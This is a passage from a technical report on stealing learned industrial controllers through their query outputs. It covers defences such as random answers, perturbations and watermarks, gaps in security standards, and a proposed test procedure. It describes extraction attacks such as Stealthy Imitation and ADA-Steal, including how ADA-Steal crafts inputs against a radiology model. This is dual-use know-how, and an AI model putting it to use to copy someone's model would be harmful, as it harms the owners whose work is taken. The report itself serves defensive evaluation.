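Zhuang argues that the defence doesn't reduce the policy's utility, because valid queries still get correct answers. This is true only while the plant stays within the range covered in training.

The plant may leave that range without any fault. If a reading's values were independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the next value is lower or higher than all N earlier ones would be 2/(N + 1). With five readings and a million recorded states, up to one state in 100,000 would then fall outside the limits, or about one every 4.6 days for a column whose controller acts every four seconds. The true rate is probably lower, because training usually covers a wider range of states than normal operation. Successive readings are also correlated, so the plant would leave the range less often but stay outside for longer.

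Faults are more serious. A broken temperature sensor might report its maximum value until someone replaces it, and the controller would respond with random valve openings the whole time.

In the earlier example of an unstable plant, the distance from the target follows x′ = 1.2x + u, and the controller halves it at each step with u = −0.7x. Suppose that u and the valid range of x are both limited to between −1 and 1, and that a disturbance pushes x to 1.1. The usual action, −0.77, would bring x back to 0.55. A random action returns x to the valid range only if it is below −0.32, which has a probability of 34%. Otherwise, x stays outside and the next action is random too. If x passes 5, no allowed action can bring it back.

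A plant's safety interlocks may well shut it down before anything breaks, but an unnecessary shutdown is also expensive. The claim that the defence has no drawbacks therefore holds for a simulated robot that never encounters a fault, but not for a plant.

The owner can reduce the danger by using random answers where they do little harm, such as on a test interface where no action moves a valve. A company that hosts policies for customers has a harder problem, because a strange state could come from a thief or from a customer's plant in trouble.

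### What a safe fallback reveals

A safer controller would respond to an invalid state by keeping the valves where they are, closing the steam valve or handing over to a PID controller. Zhuang advises against ignoring invalid queries, because the lack of a response would reveal the valid range. A fixed safe action also reveals the range, because the attacker soon learns to recognise that action.

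It might even help Stealthy Imitation, because a copy learns a constant answer almost immediately. The attack would then give those states a low weight and move its queries towards the valid range. This is an inference from how the attack works, because the results above cover only random actions.

A PID fallback would hide the limits better, because its output changes with the readings. An engineer could also tune it to match the policy near the edge of the range. But a PID formula is easy to imitate too, so the attack might still drift towards the valid states.

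For a live plant, however, revealing the range does less harm than delaying the safe action, which an operator needs immediately when a column is flooding. The attacker still has to collect enough answers to train a copy, and the owner has other ways to make that difficult.

### Why independent noise fails

The owner has to alter valid answers to hinder an attacker who sends only valid queries. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed Model Privacy, a framework for comparing such defences. It covers regression, where a model's output is a number, so it suits outputs such as a valve opening better than theories about classifiers do.

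In this framework, the owner's model is f\*. It answers each query Xᵢ with f\*(Xᵢ) + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a deliberate perturbation. The attacker collects n answers and fits a copy, f̂. Two quantities describe the result:

- The **utility loss**, U, is the average of eᵢ² over an honest user's queries.
- The **privacy level** is the expected squared gap between f̂ and f\*, assuming that the attacker uses the best available attack and that f\* is the hardest model of its type to steal.

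Wang and colleagues compare defences only at equal utility loss. Without that condition, a useless service that returned pure noise would rank best, because no one could steal its functionality.

An attacker can average away independent random noise added to every answer, which is the obvious defence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces it to 0.01, while an honest customer's plant has to act on every noisy answer. The attacker doesn't need to repeat queries, because fitting a curve through many noisy points has a similar effect. For an attacker who fits a polynomial, the privacy level is roughly proportional to U/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of queries, n, grows.

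Similarly, in a test on a hate-speech classifier, randomly shuffling some of the answers left the attacker about as successful as with no defence.

Noise that is correlated across answers is harder to average out than independent noise. In one version, the correlation between the noise in two answers k queries apart falls in proportion to k^−γ, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, averaging a million answers reduces the noise variance to roughly a thousandth, compared with a millionth for independent noise.

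In the extreme case, the defence adds the same constant to every answer. Averaging the answers does not remove this constant, so the attacker learns the model plus it, and the squared error stays at U however many queries they send. Wang and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who predicts each answer from the nearest recorded ones, no other defence with the same utility loss does better by more than a constant factor.

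This is weak protection for a controller, though. The honest customer's plant runs with the same constant error, so the thief's copy controls a plant as well as the service does. Model Privacy measures how far the copy is from the original model, but a thief only wants a controller that works. Roughly, the copy is worse than what customers receive only if the privacy level exceeds the utility loss.

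### Perturbations that depend on the query

To achieve that, the owner has to choose perturbations that each look harmless but together mislead the attacker. Wang and colleagues designed one such defence, Order Disguise, for attackers who fit polynomials.

Suppose the true model is quadratic. The attacker tries polynomials of several orders and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. Order Disguise calculates two patterns from the queries. The first follows a higher-order polynomial closely enough that the attacker chooses the wrong order, and the second makes the resulting curve predict badly. It then adds the patterns and scales the sum to the permitted utility loss.

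In a simulation, the owner's model was f\*(x) = (2x − 1)², and the attacker sent between 20 and 500 queries. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to recover the model. Independent noise hardly helped. Of the defences tested, only Order Disguise had a privacy level higher than its utility loss.

Another of their defences uses perturbations to mislead the attacker about which inputs matter. In a linear model with 40 inputs, only 15 of which affected the output, the perturbations led the attacker's method to select irrelevant inputs. A similar defence on a distillation column might convince an attacker that the steam valve responds to a sensor that has no effect on it.

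Neither defence is ready for use on a controller. Both calculate their perturbations from a whole batch of queries, but a controller receives one state at a time and must respond before the next arrives. Wang and colleagues show that even correlated noise can lose strength when queries arrive one by one, because the owner can no longer arrange the noise by input value. They leave the best defence for this setting as an open problem. Order Disguise also assumes the owner knows how the attacker will fit the copy.

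The perturbations were also very large. The main comparison allowed a utility loss of 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 in a function that ranges from 0 to 1. An error of that size would put a valve off by half its travel, which few operators would accept.

### How much error a plant can absorb

Some machines tolerate more perturbation than others. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* tests an adversary that adds independent noise to a robot's actions. For a simulated cart balancing a pole, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 severely reduced the reward. HalfCheetah's reward fell only gradually as the standard deviation rose to 2. An owner would therefore have to test any perturbation on the system it is meant to protect.

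The effect of a perturbation depends on its pattern as well as its size. Suppose a plant under control follows x′ = rx + e, where x is the distance from the target, r is the share of that distance that remains after each step, and e is the perturbation. The table compares independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a constant error of 0.1, both of which have a utility loss of 0.01.

| | Typical distance with independent noise | Distance with a constant error |
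|---|---|---|
| Fast correction, r = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Slow correction, r = 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The plant smooths out independent noise much as the attacker does, but a constant error pushes it in the same direction at every step. The perturbations hardest for the attacker to remove can therefore also be the hardest for the plant to absorb, and the utility loss doesn't distinguish constant error from independent noise. An integral term, the part of a PID controller that responds to accumulated error, could correct a constant offset if it acted after the perturbation.

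*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) describes one of the few defences aimed at an attacker who only watches. The defence trains several policies together, each of which does the task nearly as well as possible. The training also penalises anything an observer could learn by imitating the group. For example, the policies might pass an obstacle on different sides, so that a copy that averages their actions hits it.

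The robot loses little performance because every action comes from a good policy. However, the defence might fail against a copy that can reproduce both routes instead of averaging them. A plant owner would also have to test several policies and the switches between them for safety, and there may not be several equally good strategies for controlling a valve that holds a liquid level.

### Marks that prove theft

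A watermark can help an owner prove that a competitor's robot is running their policy, though it doesn't prevent theft. Chen and colleagues' watermark required someone to put the suspected policy into special states. In December 2025, *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* introduced CoNoCo, which needs only a recording of the robot's movements.

CoNoCo works with policies that choose their actions partly at random:

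a_k = μ(o_k) + Σ(o_k)·ε_k

Here μ(o_k) is the average action for observation o_k at step k, ε_k is random noise and Σ(o_k) sets its strength. Normally, each noise value is independent of the one before. CoNoCo replaces these values with a sequence, W_k, which it generates from a secret seed and filters so that most of its energy lies in a secret frequency band. It then rescales the sequence so that every action is as likely as before at any single step, and only the relation between successive steps changes.

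To check a suspect's robot, the owner regenerates the sequence from the seed and stretches it to match the recording's frame rate. The owner may not know how often the suspect's policy acts, so they try a range of speeds. They then compare the sequence with the robot's velocity in the secret band.

The comparison uses coherency, which works like a correlation coefficient for a single frequency. Its magnitude runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. A robot's mechanics amplify and delay the signal, but coherency stays the same if they do so linearly and consistently over time. The owner can therefore put the mark into the motor torques and look for it in the velocity. If R is the power of the mark divided by the power of everything else in the recording at that frequency, coherency has magnitude √(R/(R + 1)). This is 0.71 when the two powers are equal and 0.30 when the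 mark has a tenth of the power of everything else.

One test of CoNoCo used a real RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot that drove to random targets while motion-capture cameras recorded it. Over 40 repetitions with 50 seconds of data each, CoNoCo was consistently among the best of four methods at detection, and detectors with the wrong key didn't find the mark. In simulation, detection was near-perfect, even from ordinary video. About 1,000 actions were enough in most tasks.

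The mark can affect performance. On the pole-balancing task, the researchers' usual frequency band interfered with control, so they had to move the mark to lower frequencies. CoNoCo also needs a policy with some randomness. A plant controller that always gives the same action for the same state has no noise to replace, so its owner would have to add some.

The larger problem is that CoNoCo's mark may not survive functionality stealing. Someone who copies the policy file and its noise generator also copies the mark. But a policy trained on recorded actions mainly learns the average action, μ, and averages out the noise that carries the mark. Liu and colleagues' watermark for larger robot models also failed to transfer to policies trained on the marked outputs.

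The CoNoCo paper accepts that such training, which it calls distillation, might remove the mark. It relies on the untested argument that copying a policy trained on vast and varied recordings would cost too much, and adds that an imperfect copy is worth less. The argument is least convincing for small controllers like Hopper's, which Stealthy Imitation copied without any recordings.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, aimed to watermark a policy so that copies of it inherit the mark. Their policy assigns parts of a task to different software agents and does not control machinery. An attacker can learn to imitate it from the logs that companies keep for billing and debugging.

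DUOW scores the agents at every step. If the best two have similar scores, a secret key determines which one gets the work, and these choices form a mark in the log. At the default settings, the permitted gap is (1 − s)², where s is the best score, so it is 0.04 for a score of 0.8 and 0.16 for 0.6. Even with the mark in every step, which changed about half the choices, the system's success rate stayed above 99% of its original value. The researchers also report that an owner can verify the mark after losing up to 90% of the log, because the mark repeats and a majority vote fills the gaps.

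Zhang and colleagues say that a cloned policy retains the mark because the mark is part of the policy's decisions. This is somewhat doubtful, because their published rule picks between the two agents using the step number and the position in a hidden message, not the content of the query. These choices would look random to a copy that learns only which agent suits which query.

To survive in a copied controller, a watermark would have to change the action in the same way whenever the same state occurs. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has some freedom to carry a watermark in its choice of side. A valve controller has much less freedom, because two openings that work almost equally well may differ by less than the copy's ordinary error.

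### Monitoring and restricting access

An owner can also look for suspicious queries. Each state a controller receives should follow from the previous state and action, so a monitor could predict the next state and raise an alarm when a query is too far from the prediction. This check isn't possible for separate photographs. Stealthy Imitation draws its queries independently, so two consecutive values of a reading differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. A column's temperature normally changes far less than that in four seconds.

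If the monitor only alerts a person, it doesn't interfere with control, although real faults will also set it off. It would miss an attacker who uses a simulator to generate believable sequences, or a listener who sends no queries. It also can't warn the owner about a buyer who tests the controller on a disconnected bench.

Rate limits slow an attacker, but they do little to protect a fast robot or stop someone with several accounts. A limit set at the plant's normal query rate does not restrict an honest customer. A cap on total queries is less useful, because a plant that sends one query every four seconds in normal operation sends almost 7.9 million a year. If the service stops answering a customer who exceeds the limit, the plant loses its controller, so it needs a local fallback.

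Network separation keeps the controller away from office networks and the internet. A one-way link, for example, can send measurements out of the plant without letting false readings in. Separation blocks queries from outside without changing the control actions.

It offers no protection against an engineer inside the plant or an infected maintenance laptop, and a company that sells access to a hosted policy can't isolate that policy from its customers. Outgoing data is also a risk if the plant exports its sensor readings together with the controller's actions, because anyone who obtains those records has the data needed for behavioural cloning.

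## Do present security evaluations cover such systems, and should they?

Published evaluations of model stealing hardly cover learned controllers, and the main standards for plants and robots don't mention the theft of a model through its outputs. There is a reasonable case for testing these controllers, and it is strongest when outsiders can query a policy but can't simply take its files.

### What researchers have attacked

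*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) collects 97 papers that present methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 target image classifiers. The others cover fields such as object detection, text classification, large language models, graph data, recommender systems and autonomous driving. The paper gives no count for these smaller fields and doesn't mention controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The studies of policy theft by Behzadan and Hsu, Chen and colleagues, Sajid and colleagues, and Zhuang and colleagues would make up about 4% of the collection if it included all four.

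Coverage is narrow even within image classification. All but two of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, collections of small pictures of everyday objects, handwritten digits and clothing. None attacked newer designs such as the vision transformer. Oliynyk and colleagues also sorted the papers by what the attacker knows about the victim's architecture, training data and outputs. A quarter of the 24 resulting combinations had no papers, and more than half had at most three.

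Attack results don't always carry over from one image dataset to another. One attack based on random noise works on classifiers of MNIST digits but not on classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. How well attacks do on photographs is therefore not a reliable guide to the security of a distillation column's controller.

Zhuang gives a better reason for concern than the field's neglect, which doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. He argues that most studies underestimate how vulnerable models are because they assume an attacker who knows the victim's environment or has public data similar to the victim's. Although an attacker who knows more should do more damage, the argument makes sense if owners conclude from such studies that hiding the environment is enough protection. Stealthy Imitation copied simulated robots' policies without access to their environment, which shows that hiding it may not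 be enough.

### What standards, guidance and law ask for

Seven official or widely used texts bear on the question. Two describe attacks on AI in general: the US standards institute's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) and ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Three concern industrial equipment. IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, and ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the third, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with eight partner agencies. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The last two texts are European Union laws.

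| Text | Model extraction | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Named | No category of their own |
| MITRE ATLAS | Named | No category of their own |
| IEC 62443 | Not named | Not named |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Not named | Not named |
| CISA guidance, 2025 | Not in its table of AI risks | Names reinforcement learning as a technique |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Only as part of "confidentiality attacks" | Not named |
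| EU Machinery Regulation | Not named | Names machine learning in safety functions |

HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* describes a taxonomy that includes model extraction and focuses on predictive and generative AI. A policy that sets a valve does not fit neatly into either group. ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. It lists extracting a model through its query interface and training a substitute model to prepare other attacks. Both entries could describe the theft of a policy, but neither mentions difficulties specific to controllers, such as unknown sensor ranges.

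IEC 62443 requires measures such as access control, restricted data flow and protection of confidential data. These help protect the policy file and limit who can reach the controller, but they don't stop an authorised customer from collecting its outputs. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. An owner could therefore comply with both standards without finding out how many queries it takes to copy the controller.

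Guidance from CISA and its partners comes closer to the subject. Its table of AI risks, which they call non-exhaustive, covers manipulation of data, models and software. The table's example of an attack specific to AI is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The guidance also warns that a model may retain traces of the process measurements used to train it, which could reveal intellectual property or patterns of activity. Pan and colleagues demonstrated a leak of this kind by reconstructing floor plans from a simulated robot's actions.

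The guidance focuses less on AI that controls equipment directly. Its examples for local controllers are small predictive models that classify data, for instance to detect anomalies. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. If every operator followed this advice strictly, there would be few autonomous policies to steal, but the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili already operate valves themselves.

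Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against attacks such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". The last term is broad enough to cover extraction, but the article gives no method for testing it. A policy that only saves steam, while separate interlocks keep the plant safe, may not count as high-risk. The obligations have also been delayed to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

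The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, deals with learned behaviour more directly. It has special rules for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and it requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A policy that stops learning before installation may fall outside the rules on evolving behaviour. The regulation is meant to prevent tampering and accidents, so it covers theft only if the theft leads to one of these.

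### The case for wider evaluation

The gap matters only if something important goes untested. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Stealing a policy differs in kind from stealing a classifier.
2. Tests designed for classifiers miss vulnerable controllers.
3. A copied policy can help someone attack physical equipment.
4. Defences against copying can make the equipment less safe.

If all four premises are true, owners of learned controllers need their own tests, both for the theft and for any defenses they install against it. The evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

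The claim that stealing a controller differs in kind from stealing an ordinary image classifier is well supported, at least in simulation. An attacker who copies a controller may have to discover the range of every sensor, and the copy's mistakes change the states it encounters next. Neither problem arises with an ordinary image classifier. But the difference shouldn't be exaggerated, because once Stealthy Imitation has found suitable states, it trains the final copy much as the Knockoff Nets attack does, on recorded inputs and outputs.

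There is moderate evidence that classifier tests miss vulnerable controllers. Zhuang and colleagues adapted DFME, the attack that generates its own images, to three simulated robots, and every version produced poor copies. An owner who had tried only DFME would have considered all three policies safe, but Stealthy Imitation copied two of them almost perfectly.

A cruder test might have detected the risk to one of those two, the Hopper policy. At one query budget, queries drawn from a fixed normal distribution produced a fairly good copy of it. An attacker without the environment couldn't have known the copy was good, but an owner could have found out by running each copy in the simulator. Nobody seems to have tried crude tests on a range of industrial controllers and counted what they missed, so it is unknown whether they would work on such systems.

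The evidence that copies help with physical attacks is the weakest. In CartPole and Pong, some of the altered observations researchers developed on a copy also misled the victim, but no one has shown a stolen policy contributing to damage in a real plant. Wang and Luan argue that researchers shouldn't study attacks in isolation, because a stolen model can help an attacker recover training data or create adversarial examples. One attack can also hinder another, as in a study they cite where planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger) in a model made later extraction less effective.

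There are sound engineering reasons to think that defences can be dangerous, although no one has measured the danger on a plant. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Zhuang's defence instead responds with a random action when a broken sensor reports an impossible value.

An ordinary evaluation could easily overlook the harm from random answers outside the valid range, because that harm appears only during a fault or an unusual disturbance. In their review of robot security, Gong and colleagues record the "utility cost" of each defence, meaning its side effects on the system's normal behaviour. Random answers outside the valid range have almost no utility cost by this definition.

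Together, the premises justify testing controllers that are exposed to queries, and testing any defence that can change a live controller's actions. They don't show that policy theft is a major source of physical danger.

### A check from radiology

Medical imaging, another safety-critical field, offers a check on the claim that classifier tests miss vulnerable models. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Their attack, ADA-Steal, needs no medical images. The attacker can submit any picture and read the report, but doesn't know the model's architecture, training data or vocabulary.

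The difficulty is that ordinary photographs produce dull answers. The victim, CheXagent, responds to them with simple, repetitive reports that seldom mention a disease, so a copy learns little about sick patients. ADA-Steal tries to draw out more varied reports in three steps:

1. The attacker submits 500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of everyday things, and trains a copy on the victim's reports.
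2. A public language model, Zephyr-7B, writes examples of normal and abnormal findings for chest X-rays. It never sees a picture.
3. The attacker alters each photograph slightly so that the copy's report should move towards one of these descriptions, then submits the altered photograph to the victim.

The alteration uses the fast gradient sign method, which Behzadan and Hsu also used against CartPole policies:

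δ = ε · sign(∇L(M_a(X), Ȳ))

Here X is the photograph, M_a is the copy, Ȳ is the desired description and L measures how far the copy's report is from Ȳ. The size of the change, ε, was 0.2 in the main experiment. As published, the method adds δ to the photograph, which would increase L and move the report away from Ȳ, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign.

The attacker repeats the process until the budget of 1,500 queries runs out. In one example, the victim model responded to an altered picture of a mushroom with findings of an enlarged heart and low lung volumes.

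Shen and colleagues compared ADA-Steal with the older Knockoff Nets attack on two collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray. The most relevant measure is the RadGraph score, which measures how closely the medical findings in a generated report, and the relations between them, match those in a reference report. The table gives each copied model's score as a percentage of the victim model's.

| Attacker's starting model | X-rays | Before the attack | Knockoff Nets | ADA-Steal |
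|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS, a general model | MIMIC-CXR | 4% | 60% | 75% |
| IDEFICS, a general model | IU X-Ray | 1% | 54% | 74% |
| CheXagent without its medical language training | MIMIC-CXR | 3% | 79% | 90% |
| CheXagent without its medical language training | IU X-Ray | 2% | 84% | 99% |

The IDEFICS results are the fairer test. The other copy has the victim's architecture, which the attacker isn't supposed to know, and it apparently kept the part of CheXagent that processes images.

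The results only partly support the claim about missed vulnerabilities. The paper's abstract says that existing attacks are not effective against such models, but Knockoff Nets reached between 54% and 84% of the victim's clinical score. An owner who ran this older attack would have seen that the model was vulnerable but underestimated how badly. For controllers, the adapted DFME attack gave no useful indication that they were vulnerable. One likely reason for the difference is that any photograph is a valid input to CheXagent, whereas a made-up sensor reading may be far outside a controller's range.

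The choice of inputs still mattered. When the attacker started with random pixels instead of photographs, the copy's clinical score was zero. Starting with real X-rays also gave worse results than starting with photographs, scoring 7.9 on MIMIC-CXR compared with 14.1. The researchers had expected real X-rays to give the best results an attacker could achieve. They suggest that the added noise distorted the X-rays.

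ADA-Steal's copy of a second victim, Med-Flamingo, scored 134% of the victim's result on overlap of wording but only 44% on clinical content. IDEFICS had already scored 114% on wording before it learned anything from the victim, so a high score doesn't prove theft or competence. CheXagent itself scored only 20.7 out of 100 on clinical content for MIMIC-CXR, so a copy that comes close to it is not necessarily good at radiology.

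Shen and colleagues didn't test any defences. They point out that existing defences typically add noise to a model's predictions, which doesn't suit long written reports, and that medical reports have to remain truthful. The owner of a plant controller faces a similar conflict between adding noise to hinder theft and keeping the controller's outputs correct.

The medical study isn't fully independent of Stealthy Imitation. Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz worked on both, and Zhuang was one of the medical study's two joint first authors. The case for evaluating systems other than classifiers would be stronger if another group repeated either result.

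### Can existing methods be extended?

One objection is that controllers don't need their own kind of evaluation. Oliynyk and colleagues based their recommendations on attacks on image classifiers but say that all of them apply to other fields. They also expect their description of the attacker to transfer with some adaptation, since every attacker has some knowledge, a goal and a limited number of queries.

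They are largely right about the method. An evaluator should state what the attacker knows and compare each attack with suitable alternatives, whether the victim model recognises birds or controls a valve. Their claim is more cautious than it first appears. In their example of predicting a vehicle's path, success means a small deviation in metres instead of a high percentage of correct labels. Physical limits also restrict which inputs make sense, but they leave this problem to future work.

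The details need more adaptation for a controller. Their formula for fidelity counts only exact agreement, which is too strict for continuous actions. Their three types of output are labels, probabilities and explanations, none of which describes how far to open a valve. Their "data-free" attacker has no real data but, in the image attacks they reviewed, can still create valid images, whereas the attacker in Stealthy Imitation doesn't know what a valid input looks like.

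So the objection defeats the idea that controllers need an entirely new discipline. It doesn't show that tests already run on classifiers are enough.

### Do easier attacks make the tests unnecessary?

Another objection is that a thief would more likely take the policy file, and a saboteur would more likely break into the control system. This is probably correct for many plants. An owner who leaves the file unencrypted on a shared server should fix that before measuring how well the policy resists being copied through millions of queries.

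Query limits could protect some systems. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of AI in practice, though not specifically of controllers, in which most deployed models couldn't be queried at all and some others allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. Stealthy Imitation needed about 5 million queries to copy Hopper well, so a firm limit of 1,000 would stop it. The attack on CheXagent used only 1,500. Because each answer contains all of a controller's outputs, 12 suitable queries would be enough to copy a linear controller with 11 readings, so even a limit of 100 might not protect it.

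However, the second most common answer in the same survey was that queries were unlimited. A company that hosts a policy for its customers has to answer their queries. If it has protected the policy file very well, copying the policy from those answers is one of the few ways left to steal it. There are no public figures on how often thieves use each method, so an owner has to start by considering who can reach the controller and what they can do there.

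Testing also takes fairly little time and hardware for the owner, who usually has the simulator and can query the policy offline. Each Stealthy Imitation experiment took less than two hours on a single graphics card. A modest risk can justify that much testing, though probably not an expensive defence.

### What if operators care more about keeping the plant running?

Plant operators usually put availability and integrity before confidentiality. CISA and its partners seem to share these priorities. When they list the consequences of AI risks, they repeatedly mention lost availability and threats to safety, but not the loss of a valuable model.

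This order is sensible and a good reason to reject a defence that endangers the plant. But the three goals aren't always separate. If a copy of the policy helps an attacker choose false sensor readings, keeping the policy secret also helps protect the integrity of control.

The vendor, rather than the operator, may also be the one who wants the policy kept secret. A vendor that sells the same kind of controller to many plants could lose business if a competitor copied it, so the vendor has a reason to add a defence. But the operator bears the risk if that defence causes problems during a fault.

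CISA and its partners recommend that vendors tell customers when they discover that an AI system may act inappropriately. That recommendation would cover a controller designed to respond to some readings with random valve openings. Even an operator who doesn't mind the policy being copied should therefore ask whether the vendor has protected it, and what the protected controller does when a sensor fails.

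## How should a learned controller be tested for functionality stealing?

An owner can test a learned controller by attacking it the way a likely thief would, then letting the copy run a simulated plant. The aim is a finding such as "an outsider with a million queries can make a copy that earns 80% of our controller's return". There seems to be no published procedure for this, but most of the parts exist:

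1. Decide what is worth stealing and which harm matters.
2. List the attackers, with their access and prior knowledge.
3. Choose attacks for each attacker, including a simple one.
4. Set the query budgets.
5. Run each copy in closed loop, so that its actions determine the states it receives next.
6. Repeat the test with defences switched on, against an attacker who knows about them.
7. Report the results, including the attacks that failed.

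The attacker descriptions, baselines, query counts and reporting rules come from Oliynyk and colleagues' recommendations. Running a policy in closed loop is normal practice in robotics. This report adds starting from a specific harm and testing the protected controller during sensor faults. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on an industrial controller, so it will probably need adjusting.

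### The harm and the attackers

What counts as a successful theft depends on the harm the owner is worried about. Return matters most if the concern is a competitor, and fidelity if it is sabotage. Setting the threshold before the test, for example at a return ratio of 0.9, helps because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

A thief may also want only part of the policy. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which copies of an image classifier scored higher with the same number of queries when they had to reproduce only some of its categories. A competitor might want only the start-up sequence of a distillation column, so the test should score that sequence separately.

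Few of the 47 papers in one review stated explicitly what the attacker could know and do, and in some the experiments didn't match what was stated. The review recommends specifying the attacker's data, query budget, knowledge of the victim's architecture, any pre-trained models and the form of the victim's outputs. For a controller, the owner should also specify whether the attacker knows the range of each reading and can use the environment.

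| Attacker | Access | Likely knowledge | Attacks to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted policy | Can submit states | Sensor ranges at their own plant | Random queries within those ranges |
| Intruder who can reach the controller | Can submit states | Number of readings | Queries from a fixed normal distribution, Stealthy Imitation |
| Listener on the plant network | Can record states and actions | Perhaps what each reading measures | Behavioural cloning from the recordings |
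| Buyer of a robot | Can submit states and run the robot | Normal operation | Behavioural cloning, then DAgger |

For an insider who can open the policy file, the owner should check the file's permissions instead.

### Choosing attacks that are strong enough

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing an attack only with others that assume the same knowledge. A suitable baseline for the intruder is to draw queries from a fixed normal distribution. If these queries work as well as Stealthy Imitation, the controller is vulnerable even to an unsophisticated attacker.

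Comparing the stolen copy with two other controllers also helps to interpret the results. The first is a controller that the tester builds without the victim, such as a tuned PID loop. A competitor gains little from a stolen copy that performs no better than this. The second is a copy trained on the victim's real states, which gives an idea of the worst case. If that copy also fails, the attacker had problems beyond finding the right states. On PandaSlide, this comparison could have shown how much of the failure came from difficulty in learning the push.

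A test with weak attacks can make a model look safer than it is. To examine which conditions affect an attack's success, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three classifiers on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and made 180 copies of each. The copies differed in architecture, the attacker's images, the number of queries (1,000 to 45,000) and how the attacker selected them.

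The attackers' own estimates of success were often wrong. Those who made 1,000 queries with images from a diffusion model overestimated their success. Their copies agreed with the victims on 89–96% of held-out generated images but on only 66–67% of real test photographs. Attackers who used CINIC-10, a more difficult collection of photographs, underestimated their success. With 45,000 queries, their copies agreed with the victims on 76–83% of the attackers' own images and 88–92% of the test photographs.

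An owner should therefore score a copy on states from the plant's real operation, which the attacker may not have. This is especially important for Stealthy Imitation, where a large error on the attacker's queries can mean that the attacker has found the states the plant visits in operation.

Attacks with small query budgets are also more dangerous than earlier work suggested. Attacks without real images usually take millions of queries, but Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber needed only 10,000 to reach 76–79% agreement. They used active learning, in which an early copy helps choose the next queries. In their comparison, the best earlier attack that also saw only labels reached 88% accuracy, but used 8 million queries.

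This result may not carry over to a plant, because the attacker's image generator had already learned from a vast number of real pictures. An attacker is unlikely to find anything similar for the readings of an unfamiliar column.

The best architecture for the copy depended on the number of queries. With 1,000 queries, the smaller network ResNet-18 made better copies of a ResNet-34 victim than another ResNet-34 did, but with 45,000 queries ResNet-34 was better. A tester should therefore try several sizes of copy at each query budget.

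When the copy and the victim had the same architecture and the attacker had 45,000 original images, the copies reproduced 95–98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21–51% of their mistakes. More accurate classifiers were therefore easier to copy faithfully. If the same is true of controllers, a test on a half-trained policy would underestimate the risk to the finished one. High average fidelity could also hide poor agreement in the states where the victim reacts badly, and those states may interest a saboteur most.

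All three victim models recognised the same ten kinds of object. The study is a good guide to what a tester should vary, but its results can't be used to predict how much each factor matters for a controller.

### Setting the query budget

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish between the query budget, which is the most queries the attacker can submit, and the number of queries the attack needs. The budget depends on the controller's response rate, the price of a query and any limits the owner enforces, while the number needed is measured by experiment.

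The tester should run each attack at several query budgets up to the maximum, for example 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million, because more queries don't always help the attacker, as in the attacks on PickAndPlace.

Every answer from the victim counts as a query, including those the attacker uses to check the copy, discards as saturated, or requests twice to detect a random reply. An attack that uses 800,000 answers for training and 200,000 for checking has used a million queries.

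### Why the simulator comes first

Random queries to a live controller could trip the plant's interlocks, and a poor copy could damage equipment if it ran the plant. Testers should therefore try both the queries and the copy in a simulator first, then on isolated hardware, such as the real controller on a test bench with a computer simulating the sensors and motors. Bench tests can reveal rounding, delays and query limits that the simulator leaves out.

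Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend attacking deployed services, because their query limits can stop an attack that works in the laboratory. They warn that this can harm the service owner's intellectual property, and that the model may change during the test. An owner who attacks their own controller on a test bench avoids both problems.

The copy should normally run at the victim's control rate and receive the same history of observations. *Physical AI* points out that changing either one alters the system under evaluation. An attacker might choose different settings, such as committing to several actions at a time to limit compounding errors, so the tester should try more than one setting and record each.

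A dangerous copy can look excellent in a simulator. In the unstable plant from earlier sections, the distance from the target follows x′ = 1.2x + u, and the victim uses u = −0.7x. Suppose a copy reacts too strongly, with u = −1.1x. In the simulator, the copy removes 90% of the distance at each step, while the victim removes half.

Now suppose that the real plant applies each action one step late. The distance then follows

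xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − kxₜ₋₁

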